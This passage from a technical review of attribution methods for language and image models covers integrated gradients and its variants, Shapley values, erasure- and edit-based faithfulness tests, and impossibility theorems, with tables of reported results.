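The results on images are nevertheless good. Walker and colleagues used 5,000 ImageNet photographs and three networks. In the insertion test, they started from a blurred picture and restored the highest-ranked pixels first, so a good ranking gives a high score. In the deletion test, they blacked out the highest-ranked pixels first, so a good ranking gives a low one. These are the results for ResNet-101:

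| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.498 | 0.181 |
| Rising part only | 0.535 | 0.148 |
| Integrated decision gradients | 0.592 | 0.108 |

The method also came first in the other ten comparisons. Part of the gain came from placing most of the gradient steps where the logit grows, which the method finds by first running the model at evenly spaced scales. In a separate comparison on the same network, slope weighting with evenly spaced steps raised the insertion score from 0.513 to 0.546, and moving the steps raised it to 0.586.

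In one of their examples, 31 of the 50 steps fell below α = 0.2. A photograph is dim but recognisable in that range, whereas Liu and colleagues found that a language model's gradients concentrate on the first tokens there. If the score also changes quickly in that range, slope weighting would amplify the distortion. *GrAInS* used no α below 0.2 for text, which leaves out much of the range that these image methods favour, and still got useful attributions. Neither Miglani's group nor Walker's tested a language model, so it is safer to plot both the score and the gradients along the path before deciding which part to keep, as Miglani and colleagues advise.

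Zhuo and Ge (2024), in *IG²*, bend the path itself. They start from the input and take small steps that make the network's internal activations more like those for an example of another class. These steps form the path, and the last point is the baseline. They report better attributions than earlier methods on several kinds of images and on a set of questions sorted by type. However, a baseline that an algorithm builds by altering the input may introduce its own artefacts, as Sundararajan and colleagues warned about the altered picture of a microscope.

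In *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks*, Salek and Enguehard (2025) measure distance by how strongly the model responds to a step, and follow the shortest path under that measure. They prove that only such paths satisfy a stricter form of completeness, in which the features' contributions cannot cancel each other out. The shortest path is hard to find, so they approximate it, using one technique for small models and another for large ones.

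### Scaling one word at a time

All of these methods still move the whole context together. One can instead scale a single word and leave the others at full strength. For a context with two words a and b, the curve for a is

$$
S_a(\alpha) = F(\alpha a,\, b).
$$

The curve for scaling a single word's embedding ends at the same score as the joint curve, but it starts from the score of the text with only that word blanked. Its total rise is therefore the effect of erasing that word. Scaling one word also keeps the network closer to normal conditions, because an LSTM still receives real words at all the other steps, and a transformer's first layer still receives the other tokens' embeddings unscaled.

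The single-word rises do not generally add up to the joint rise. The table compares them for three simple scores. Both inputs are 1 except in the second score, where a is 1 and b is 3.

| Score | Joint rise | Rise for a alone | Rise for b alone | Integrated gradients | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ab | 1 | 1 | 1 | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ |
| min(a, b) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 and 0 | ½ and ½ |
| a + b − ab | 1 | 0 | 0 | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ |

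When the score is ab, erasing either word removes the whole score, so adding the two single-word rises counts the same effect twice. The joint curve is α², which starts flat, while each single-word curve is a straight line.

When the score is min(a, b), both single-word curves rise from 0 to 1, but the curve for b reaches 1 at α = 1/3 and then stays flat, because a is then the smaller value. Integrated gradients assign b zero attribution, but the single-word curves show that the score also depends on b, though a third of b's full strength is enough.

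The third score describes two words that carry the same information, such as two mentions of a company's name. Either word is enough for the prediction, so erasing only one has no effect and both single-word curves are flat. Someone who looked only at those curves would wrongly conclude that neither word mattered.

The Shapley value handles joint effects by averaging over the order in which the words arrive. For two words, the share of a is

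$$
\tfrac12\bigl[F(a,0) - F(0,0)\bigr] + \tfrac12\bigl[F(a,b) - F(0,b)\bigr].
$$

Suppose that "claimed" alone gives "than" a probability of 0.05, "more" alone gives 0.40, both together give 0.55, and neither gives 0. Together, the two words add 0.10 beyond their separate effects. "More" gets ½(0.40 + 0.50) = 0.45 and "claimed" gets ½(0.05 + 0.15) = 0.10, so each receives its own effect plus half of the joint one. The single-word rises, each measured with the other word already present, would be 0.50 and 0.15. They add up to 0.65 because they count the joint effect twice.

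This averaging is feasible for short texts, although Sundararajan and colleagues objected to the amount of computation it takes. Ten words can be added in 3,628,800 orders, but these involve only 1,024 combinations of present and absent words, so 1,024 runs of the model give the exact average. Thirty words have about a billion combinations, so one has to estimate the average from a sample. The other objection by Sundararajan and colleagues still applies, because many combinations leave large gaps in the text.

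One number per word cannot distinguish all these cases. The first and third scores in the table get identical shares from both integrated gradients and the Shapley value, although the words depend on each other in one and duplicate each other in the other. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not address interactions. Plotting the single-word curves next to the joint curve is a simple way to see which case applies.

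### Sequential integrated gradients

Enguehard turned the idea of moving one word at a time into an attribution method. The concern was that a text made of half-strength words may mean something quite different from the original, or nothing at all. For each word $w$, sequential integrated gradients use their own baseline $x^{(w)}$, which is the original text with only that word replaced by the mask token:

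$$
A_w^{\text{seq}} = (e_w - e_{\text{mask}}) \cdot \int_0^1 \nabla_w F\bigl(x^{(w)} + \alpha\,(x - x^{(w)})\bigr)\, d\alpha .
$$

The method then divides all the words' scores by a common factor, which leaves their ranking as it was.

Completeness now holds only word by word. The entries for one word add up to $F(x) - F(x^{(w)})$, but the words' scores do not add up to the rise from a fully masked text. Enguehard also lists symmetry as lost, which can happen for individual embedding entries but not for whole words. If two identical words are interchangeable, masking either one changes the score by the same amount.

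Enguehard tested the method in the same experiment that compared the padding and mask baselines, where a larger fall in probability after masking the top words is better. Averaging the published results over the nine combinations of model and review set gives:

| Baseline | Integrated gradients | Sequential integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Padding | 0.19 | 0.39 |
| Mask | 0.39 | 0.41 |

With padding as the baseline, the sequential method did far better than plain integrated gradients in all nine combinations. With the mask as the baseline, plain integrated gradients nearly caught up and did better in two of the nine. Changing the baseline can therefore give most of the improvement that the sequential method gave with padding.

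Computing time grows with the length of the text, because every word needs its own path. On sentences averaging 25 words, the method takes about 25 times as long as plain integrated gradients with the same number of steps. However, it also works with fewer steps. On BERT and one set of reviews, 10 steps per word gave a fall of 0.373, against 0.352 for plain integrated gradients with 250 steps, which takes about the same time. Running the method with BERT on 2,000 longer reviews took around five days on one graphics card.

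Much of this work may be unnecessary. By completeness, a word's exact score is the difference between the model's output on the full text and its output with that word masked. Two runs of the model give this number without any gradients, and a 25-word sentence needs 26 runs in all. The path only adds how the score is divided among the entries of the embedding, which the word ranking does not use. The method is therefore a slow approximation to erasure with a mask. This similarity may also explain its good results, since the test masks words too, and Enguehard did not compare the method with erasure.

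Aghababaei and colleagues found no such advantage when they tried the method on their agency model with an all-zero baseline. It did better than plain integrated gradients on only one of two measures, and only for texts of up to about ten tokens. On short tweets it took 4.66 seconds per text instead of 0.45. Longer texts probably repeat information more often, and a method that removes one word at a time misses repeated information, as in the third score above. They did not test this explanation.

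### Routes through real words

Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, had a different worry about the straight path. Most of its points are far from the embedding of any word, and the model's gradients there may be meaningless. Their method, discretized integrated gradients, replaces the straight line with a series of points close to real words. For each word in the text, it works back from the word to the baseline:

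1. Find the 500 words whose embeddings are closest to the current word.
2. Choose one of them as the anchor, preferring words that lie roughly between the current word and the baseline.
3. Adjust the anchor so that every entry lies between the current value and the baseline. Entries that already do so stay as they are, and the others move a small step towards the baseline.
4. Use the adjusted point as the next point on the path, make the anchor the current word, and repeat, usually for 30 steps.

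The attribution multiplies the gradient at each point by the distance to the next point and adds up the results. Sanyal and Ren tried two rules for the second step. One picks the neighbour that needs the smallest adjustment, and the other picks the neighbour with the most entries already in range. Neither was consistently better.

The exact integral along such a path still satisfies completeness, but adding steps to the approximation can increase its error. On DistilBERT, going from 10 to 300 steps reduced the completeness error of plain integrated gradients from 8.1% to 0.7%. For the discretized method, the error grew from 2.3% to 11.0%, because adding steps makes the path longer instead of sampling the same path more finely. Inserting midpoints between the existing points reduces the error. The search is also slow because each step depends on the one before, so the steps cannot run in parallel.

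Sanyal and Ren report that, with the padding baseline, their method beat integrated gradients in eight of nine combinations of three models and three sets of reviews. On DistilBERT and one of the sets, masking the words their method ranked highest lowered the predicted probability by 0.31, compared with 0.25 for integrated gradients. People who ranked explanations of 50 sentences from each of two sets also preferred their method.

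Closeness to real words probably did not cause the improvement. Sanyal and Ren also tried anchors picked at random from the whole vocabulary. They measured how much the predicted class's log-probability changed after blanking the words ranked most important (more negative is better). With DistilBERT on long reviews, integrated gradients scored −0.45, random anchors −0.83 and the best version of their method −0.88. Random anchors gave about 90% of the gain, though the adjusted points may still have been closer to real words than those on a straight line.

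A stronger reason for doubt is that the discretized method's advantage in Enguehard's comparison depended on a poor baseline. With padding as the baseline, it averaged 0.24 over the nine combinations, ahead of 0.19 for plain integrated gradients. With the mask, it averaged 0.27 against 0.39 and did worse in all nine. Enguehard adds that each word moves through its own neighbours, so the meaning of the whole sentence can change along the path.

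Sinha Roy and Kundu tried to repair the method by keeping the path closer to the straight line. They placed evenly spaced points on the line, picked a real word near each one, and adjusted it in the same way. This reduced the completeness error, but the median was still between 15% and 31%. With DistilBERT on short reviews, masking the top words lowered the probability by 0.39, compared with 0.30 for the original discretized method and 0.25 for integrated gradients.

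But that comparison also changed the baseline. Sinha Roy and Kundu's method starts from the mask, while the scores they report for integrated gradients match Sanyal and Ren's results with padding. In Enguehard's tests, plain integrated gradients with the mask reached 0.45 on the same task and beat Sinha Roy and Kundu's figures in all six comparable cases. The two studies may differ in details, but together they give no good reason to use a path other than the straight line when the baseline is a mask.

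### Newer methods for generated text

Those text experiments used models that classify reviews or find answers in a passage. Enguehard suggests applying the sequential method to GPT-2, with earlier tokens fixed and later ones masked, but did not try it. Since GPT-2 has no mask token, the favourable results obtained with one may not hold for it.

Recent work on next-word prediction has tended to drop the path altogether. The Scopes of Liu and colleagues use a single gradient at full strength. Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, combine three quantities:

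$$
\text{score}_w = M_w\,(\beta\, C_w + \gamma\, I_w).
$$

$M_w$ measures how much attention carries from the word to the target through the layers. $C_w$ measures curvature, or how quickly the gradient changes as the embedding moves, so it can reveal a word's influence even where the gradient is zero. $I_w$ measures how much masking the word changes the whole set of next-word probabilities. The constants β and γ are weights. The score is never negative, so it cannot show that a word made the prediction less likely.

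The new method was tested on 2,000 texts, each containing a passage from a story, a science passage and a question about the science. A good method should trace the first token of the answer to the science passage. The score is the attribution on the relevant science words minus the attribution on the story. On four language models, integrated gradients scored between −0.41 and −0.28, and the new method scored between 4.25 and 5.10.

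The size of this gap is hard to interpret. Pramanik and colleagues say they scale the attributions to add up to 1, so the measure could not exceed 1 if no score were negative. But the negative results for integrated gradients suggest that the method puts more weight on the irrelevant story than on the labelled science words, which fits its weak results on Llama.

Path methods are still used for diffusion language models, which fill in masked text over many steps. *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (2026) computes a separate attribution at each step. The path runs straight from a chosen layer's activations with the prompt masked to its activations with the prompt present. The attributions add up exactly to the effect of inserting the prompt at that step, and a negative attribution means that the token pushed the model away from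 its eventual answer. All the prompt's tokens move along this path together, so the method divides joint effects between words much as ordinary integrated gradients does.

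## Tests of whether the highlighted words matter

Different methods often highlight different words for the same prediction. In an example from *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models* (Ding and Koehn, 2021), a transformer continues "U.S. companies wanting to expand in Europe" with "are". The plain gradient, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over slightly altered copies of the input) give three different sets of scores for the seven words.

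A heat map can't be checked against a known answer, because nobody knows which words a trained network relies on. A reader would pick "companies", since it is plural and takes "are" instead of "is", but the network may have relied on some other word that often occurs with plural verbs. A heat map that highlights "companies" would then match the reader's expectation but misidentify the word the network used. Researchers call an attribution plausible if it matches what people expect and faithful if it matches what the model does.

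### Erasing the top words

Enguehard's masking tests and the blanking tests by Liu and colleagues measure comprehensiveness, which is how far the model's score falls without the highest-ranked words. Sufficiency tests keep only those words and check whether the model still makes the same prediction. Such tests are still standard. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) masks the top tokens in Llama 3.1 8B, and *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) uses deletion to compare methods on six models.

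The weakness is that the damaged text is unnatural, so the score may fall because the model handles broken text badly. In *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh measured how often damaged text is unnatural. They counted a text as unnatural if the model gave it a lower probability than it gave 99% of 200 original texts.

For an off-the-shelf Gemma model with 2 billion parameters, deleting the top words of film-review sentences made 20% to 81% of the texts unnatural, depending on which attribution method had picked the words. Replacing the words with an unknown-word token made at least 97% of the texts unnatural. Once the model had been fine-tuned on the reviews, hardly any of the damaged texts counted as unnatural for it, but that doesn't mean they were good English. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh think fine-tuning makes a model less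 sensitive to the style of a text.

Methods also score well on erasure tests when they find a few very strong words. *DMDIntel* (2026) reports that masking the words chosen by integrated gradients greatly lowered accuracy on HateXplain, a collection of posts for detecting hate speech. But the method often picked only a narrow set of toxic keywords and missed words that mattered because of their context.

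### Grammar cases with a known answer

Subject-verb agreement can be used to test attributions without damaging the text. In "the consultant that loves the parents", the next verb should be singular because of "consultant", but "parents" could mislead the model. Ding and Koehn call nouns that match the correct verb form "cues" and other nouns "attractors". An attribution passes if the highest-scoring cue scores higher than the highest-scoring attractor. When the model predicts the wrong verb form, the attractor should score higher instead.

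The tests used three language models trained on WikiText-103, the larger of the two WikiText collections: a 3-layer LSTM, a 4-layer QRNN (a faster relative of the LSTM) and a 16-layer transformer. Integrated gradients used 100 steps. All three methods scored each word by multiplying the gradients by the word's embedding and adding up the products. Using the length of the gradient vector instead had worked much worse in a preliminary study.

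The next word depends on more than grammatical agreement. After "At the polling station people", the plural "people" requires "vote" rather than "votes", but "polling station" makes a word about voting likely. Ding and Koehn therefore replaced each model's final layer with one trained to predict only a grammatical tag, such as singular or plural, and traced that prediction to the earlier words. This isolates agreement, but the attributions no longer explain the model's next-word probability.

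Two of the datasets test whether a verb is singular or plural. The Penn Treebank has real sentences, and Syneval has constructed ones. The other two test the gender of a pronoun. CoNLL has real documents with contexts of several hundred words, and Winobias has constructed sentences such as "The bride examined the son for injuries because". The table shows the share of cases that passed. Random scores would pass about half the time.

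| Model and method | Penn Treebank | Syneval | CoNLL | Winobias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, plain gradient | 0.452 | 0.304 | 0.288 | 0.403 |
| LSTM, SmoothGrad | 0.780 | 0.950 | 0.799 | 0.984 |
| LSTM, integrated gradients | 0.816 | 0.888 | 0.585 | 0.881 |
| QRNN, plain gradient | 0.463 | 0.511 | 0.669 | 0.242 |
| QRNN, SmoothGrad | 0.575 | 0.707 | 0.503 | 0.790 |
| QRNN, integrated gradients | 0.697 | 0.797 | 0.737 | 0.768 |
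| Transformer, plain gradient | 0.551 | 0.723 | 0.674 | 0.781 |
| Transformer, SmoothGrad | 0.842 | 0.895 | 0.956 | 0.994 |
| Transformer, integrated gradients | 0.734 | 0.849 | 0.829 | 0.806 |

Integrated gradients beat the plain gradient in all 12 comparisons. On the LSTM, the plain gradient did worse than chance on every dataset, so averaging gradients over other inputs helped. But SmoothGrad, which averages over inputs close to the original text, beat integrated gradients in eight of the 12 comparisons, including all four on the transformer. On the long CoNLL documents, integrated gradients passed only 58.5% of cases with the LSTM and 82.9% with the transformer. Ding and Koehn suspect that gradients fade over long distances in recurrent networks.

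Passing this test is limited evidence, because the test compares only the nouns and accepts any noun of the right number. One test sentence begins "The fact that this happened two years ago and there was a recovery". A smaller transformer correctly predicted a singular verb, but all three methods gave the highest score to "recovery" instead of the subject, "fact". The test counts this as a success, even though either the model relied on the wrong noun or all three methods were wrong.

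Ding and Koehn added two faithfulness checks that cover every word. They replaced nouns with others of the same gender and number, for example turning "The nun bought the son a gift because" into "The woman bought the boy a gift because". They assumed the model would handle both sentences the same way, so the attributions should match. They also trained a smaller copy of each model to imitate the original and compared the two models' attributions for the same text. The table gives average correlations for the expected tag, where 1 is a perfect match.

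| Model and method | New nouns, Syneval | New nouns, Winobias | Smaller model, Penn Treebank | Smaller model, Syneval | Smaller model, CoNLL | Smaller model, Winobias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, plain gradient | 0.532 | 0.447 | 0.325 | 0.370 | 0.301 | 0.082 |
| LSTM, SmoothGrad | 0.481 | 0.560 | 0.242 | 0.453 | 0.190 | 0.071 |
| LSTM, integrated gradients | 0.736 | 0.735 | 0.548 | 0.439 | 0.256 | 0.435 |
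| QRNN, plain gradient | 0.226 | 0.566 | 0.208 | 0.228 | 0.147 | 0.212 |
| QRNN, SmoothGrad | 0.166 | 0.184 | 0.043 | 0.144 | 0.010 | 0.063 |
| QRNN, integrated gradients | 0.448 | 0.499 | 0.259 | 0.316 | 0.305 | 0.303 |
| Transformer, plain gradient | 0.367 | 0.545 | 0.160 | 0.219 | 0.289 | 0.104 |
| Transformer, SmoothGrad | 0.604 | 0.775 | 0.584 | 0.598 | 0.688 | 0.656 |
| Transformer, integrated gradients | 0.521 | 0.542 | 0.239 | 0.450 | 0.219 | 0.310 |

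SmoothGrad was the most consistent method on the transformer, while integrated gradients was usually the most consistent on the two recurrent models. Plausible attributions were not always consistent. On the LSTM, for example, SmoothGrad passed 95% of the Syneval cases, but its scores changed more than the plain gradient's when the nouns changed.

The correlations with the smaller models are harder to interpret because two networks can make the same predictions by different computations, as Hao's hand-built LSTMs do, and faithful attributions should then differ. The result does show that a method that works well on one model may not work as well on another. With integrated gradients, the QRNN passed 79.7% of the Syneval cases, while its smaller copy passed 98.1%. Ding and Koehn therefore recommend testing a method on the exact model it will be used to explain.

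### Edits that keep the text natural

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh avoided broken text by having a second language model, the editor, rewrite the important words. If a method has found the words a prediction depends on, changing just those words should be enough to change the prediction. Their test has four steps:

1. Gemma assigns a label to a text by predicting it as the next word, and an attribution method ranks the tokens.
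2. The researchers mask the top 10% of the tokens.
3. The editor fills the gaps so that the text fits a different label.
4. If Gemma's label doesn't change, they mask another 10% and try again, up to 50%.

The edited texts were unnatural by the earlier measure in at most 11% of the reported cases. The attribution methods ranked similarly with all three editors, but deletion, masks and unknown-word tokens led to conflicting rankings for the off-the-shelf model.

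The table shows the average percentage of tokens masked across the three editors, where lower is better. SST-2 contains sentences from film reviews, IMDB has longer film reviews, and AG-News has news texts on four topics. KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values by fitting a simple linear model to the outputs for altered texts.

| Method | Fine-tuned, SST-2 | Fine-tuned, IMDB | Fine-tuned, AG-News | Off-the-shelf, SST-2 | Off-the-shelf, IMDB | Off-the-shelf, AG-News |
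|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the gradient | 33.5 | 30.6 | 44.0 | 41.2 | 42.8 | 44.5 |
| Gradient times embedding | 41.0 | 36.3 | 43.3 | 43.2 | 41.6 | 43.4 |
| Erasure | 35.2 | 33.3 | 42.6 | 41.1 | 43.2 | 43.3 |
| Integrated gradients | 45.1 | 43.4 | 44.8 | 44.7 | 43.5 | 43.2 |
| KernelSHAP | 45.0 | 43.8 | 44.9 | 43.7 | 43.5 | 42.9 |
| Random | 45.0 | 43.2 | 44.7 | 44.6 | 45.8 | 43.1 |

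The sixth method, a second way of measuring the gradient's length, did about as well as the first on the fine-tuned model. Integrated gradients beat random choices only on IMDB with the off-the-shelf model, and only slightly.

Two details of the set-up may have hurt integrated gradients. The researchers used only five steps from a zero baseline, which is a coarse approximation to the integral. To explain why Gemma preferred one label to another, they also subtracted the attributions for the rival label from those for the chosen one. They first divided each list of attributions by its length, but only for integrated gradients and KernelSHAP.

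Dividing by the lengths before subtracting can change the ranking. Suppose two words have attributions of 3 and 4 for the chosen label, and 0 and 1 for the rival. Plain subtraction gives both words a score of 3. Dividing each label's pair by its length first (5 and 1) gives 0.6 and −0.2, so the second word now seems to favour the rival. The two methods treated this way are also the two that did about as badly as random choices on the fine-tuned model, so the division may have caused their poor scores. The result is evidence against this version of integrated gradients more than against the method in general.

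The test also depends on the editor, which might change a label by triggering a quirk of Gemma's instead of changing the meaning of the text. It covers only classification, where a text has a few possible labels, not open-ended next-word prediction.

### Newer tests on generated text

*Noiser* (Ghasemi Madani, Gema and colleagues, 2025) tested next-word predictions directly, on six models with about 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. The paper's own method, also called Noiser, adds random noise to one token's embedding at a time. For each token, it first finds the most noise it can add without changing the prediction. It then applies the smallest of these amounts to every token in turn, and scores each token by how far the predicted word's probability falls.

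The researchers measured faithfulness with soft erasure, which blanks parts of a token's embedding at random, with a probability that depends on the token's attribution. They added a comprehensiveness score to a sufficiency score. In the table, 0 means the attributions did no better than random ones, and higher is better. The facts are prompts such as "LeBron James professionally plays the sport of". The long-range prompts put a distracting sentence between a clue such as "Japan" and the answer, "Tokyo". For the last column, a larger Llama model predicted the missing word of a fact from only the top-ranked half of the prompt's words.

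| Method | Facts | Long-range | Biographies | Guessed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.48 | 2.25 | 1.78 | 20% |
| Gradient times embedding | 0.59 | 2.40 | 2.04 | 31% |
| Sequential integrated gradients | 0.26 | 1.36 | 2.55 | 18% |
| Erasure | 0.46 | 3.01 | 3.67 | 51% |
| Noiser | 1.81 | 5.07 | 5.58 | 45% |

Integrated gradients did better than random attributions but slightly worse, on average, than gradient times embedding, which computes a single gradient. Results varied widely between models. In the test on facts, for example, integrated gradients scored 0.20 with the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and 1.04 with the 9-billion-parameter version. The long-range averages may be unreliable because eight of the nine rival methods have the same scores for both Gemma models to four decimal places, which looks like a copying error.

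The guessing test measures plausibility, since it shows which words are useful to another model. Simple erasure did best on it, ahead of Noiser.

*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) identifies a flaw in soft erasure. Soft erasure is more likely to keep a word with a higher attribution in the sufficiency test and more likely to remove it in the comprehensiveness test. A method that gives many words high attributions therefore keeps more text in the first test and removes more in the second, which tends to raise both results regardless of how well the method ranks the words.

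On film reviews with Llama 3.1 8B, random attributions kept 80 words on average and integrated gradients kept 18. The random attributions scored higher on sufficiency (0.132 against 0.089). To correct for this, Huang and Chan raise each method's scores to a power chosen for that method, so that all methods keep the same expected number of words. For example, scores of 0.9 and 0.5 keep 70% of the words on average, and their squares, 0.81 and 0.25, keep 53%.

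The corrected test covered Llama and Mistral 7B on five datasets, with 16 steps for integrated gradients. On sufficiency, integrated gradients now scored higher than random attributions on both models (0.504 to 0.427 and 0.458 to 0.365). On comprehensiveness, they scored higher on one model (0.864 to 0.779) and tied at 0.499 on the other. Gradient times embedding scored about the same as integrated gradients. Most methods scored better than random attributions only when the test kept or removed more than half the words.

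Huang and Chan did not test Noiser, so it is unclear how much of its lead would remain after the correction. These results and the blanking tests by Liu and colleagues weaken the case for using integrated gradients in modern transformers. The method usually highlights some words that matter, but a single gradient often does as well with much less computation.

### The impossibility theorem

*Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that complete and linear attribution methods, which include integrated gradients, can do no better than random guessing on some questions about a model's behaviour. Better tests can't remove this limit.

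For example, suppose a single input has a baseline of 0 and an actual value of 1, and two models have the following scores, which change linearly between the listed points.

| | Score at 0 | Score at 0.9 | Score at 1 | Attribution | Gradient at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Second model | 0 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |

If the input drops from 1 to 0.9, the score falls in the first model but rises in the second. Completeness forces the attribution to be 0.5 in both. Suppose someone who sees only this attribution predicts a fall with probability q. That prediction is right with probability q for the first model, and the alternative is right with probability 1 − q for the second. These two probabilities add up to 1, just as they would for someone who guessed without seeing the attribution.

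The problem remains with more inputs. If a score is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, integrated gradients assign each input the change in its function between the baseline and the actual input. Reshaping any of these functions near the actual input therefore leaves every attribution unchanged if the function's values at those two points stay the same.

The theorem requires two conditions besides completeness and linearity. The possible models must include functions that can change in this way, as neural networks easily can. The question must also concern the model's behaviour close to the input, in a region small enough that the function can change outside it, between the baseline and the input. Bilodeau and colleagues apply the result to three practical tasks: describing a model's local behaviour, detecting its reliance on misleading features, and telling people what they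 could change to get a different decision.

Other questions can still be answered. The attributions from a complete method add up to exactly how much the whole context raised the score above the baseline. The gradient at the input distinguishes the two models in the table, because it is not complete and depends only on what happens near the input. The most direct approach is to run the model again. One run at 0.9 answers the question in the example, and one run without "more" would show whether the LSTM needs that word to predict "than". Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question first, since repeated runs can then outperform more complicated attribution methods.

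The theorem describes the worst case, in which one knows nothing else about the model. It does not predict how often integrated gradients fail on networks trained on text, and the paper's experiments used images and tabular data. In the grammar tests, integrated gradients beat chance on all three language models.

### Replies to the theorem

In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) argue that the problem goes beyond complete methods. They start with all the functions consistent with a model's output for one input. An explanation rules some of these out, and they call it informative only if the remaining set is less complex, measured by how well its functions can fit random noise.

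By this standard, even the gradient is uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, because the function could bend just past the point where one measures the slope. The gradient becomes informative if the model's slopes and curvature are known to be small, or if the explanation is guaranteed to hold throughout a region around the input. The proofs concern tabular data and don't analyse integrated gradients directly. They do show that the gradient is only narrowly exempt from the theorem, because a slope alone guarantees nothing about the effect of a change of any particular size.

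Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, blame the axioms. They prove that any method satisfying completeness, linearity and the rule that an irrelevant input gets zero must give

$$
A = \nabla F(x) \odot (x - x') + R,
$$

where $x'$ is the baseline and $R$ is the method's attribution for the curved part of the function. Under some further conditions, $R$ is small when the function is nearly linear, so all such methods then give almost the same answer as the gradient times the input. They conclude that completeness and the rule about irrelevant inputs are too restrictive, and keep only linearity.

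For the LSTM, the curved part matters most. In the prediction of "than", "more" had a tiny gradient score but by far the largest share, so nearly all of its share comes from the curvature. The formula shows why complete methods agree on almost linear models, but it can't be used to decide which of them to trust on a model like the LSTM.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023), replying to Bilodeau and colleagues, argues that correlated features can also make attribution fail, even for very simple functions. It proposes scoring groups of features instead of single ones. In text, that could mean giving one score to a phrase.

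*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete (putting every pair of features in order) at once. Two equally accurate models can rely on different members of a correlated pair, so a faithful ranking has to change between them. Averaging over many models makes the ranking stable but can leave correlated features tied. Tracing a single trained LSTM does not require this stability, though a second LSTM trained on the same newspaper text might give "claimed" and "more" quite different shares.
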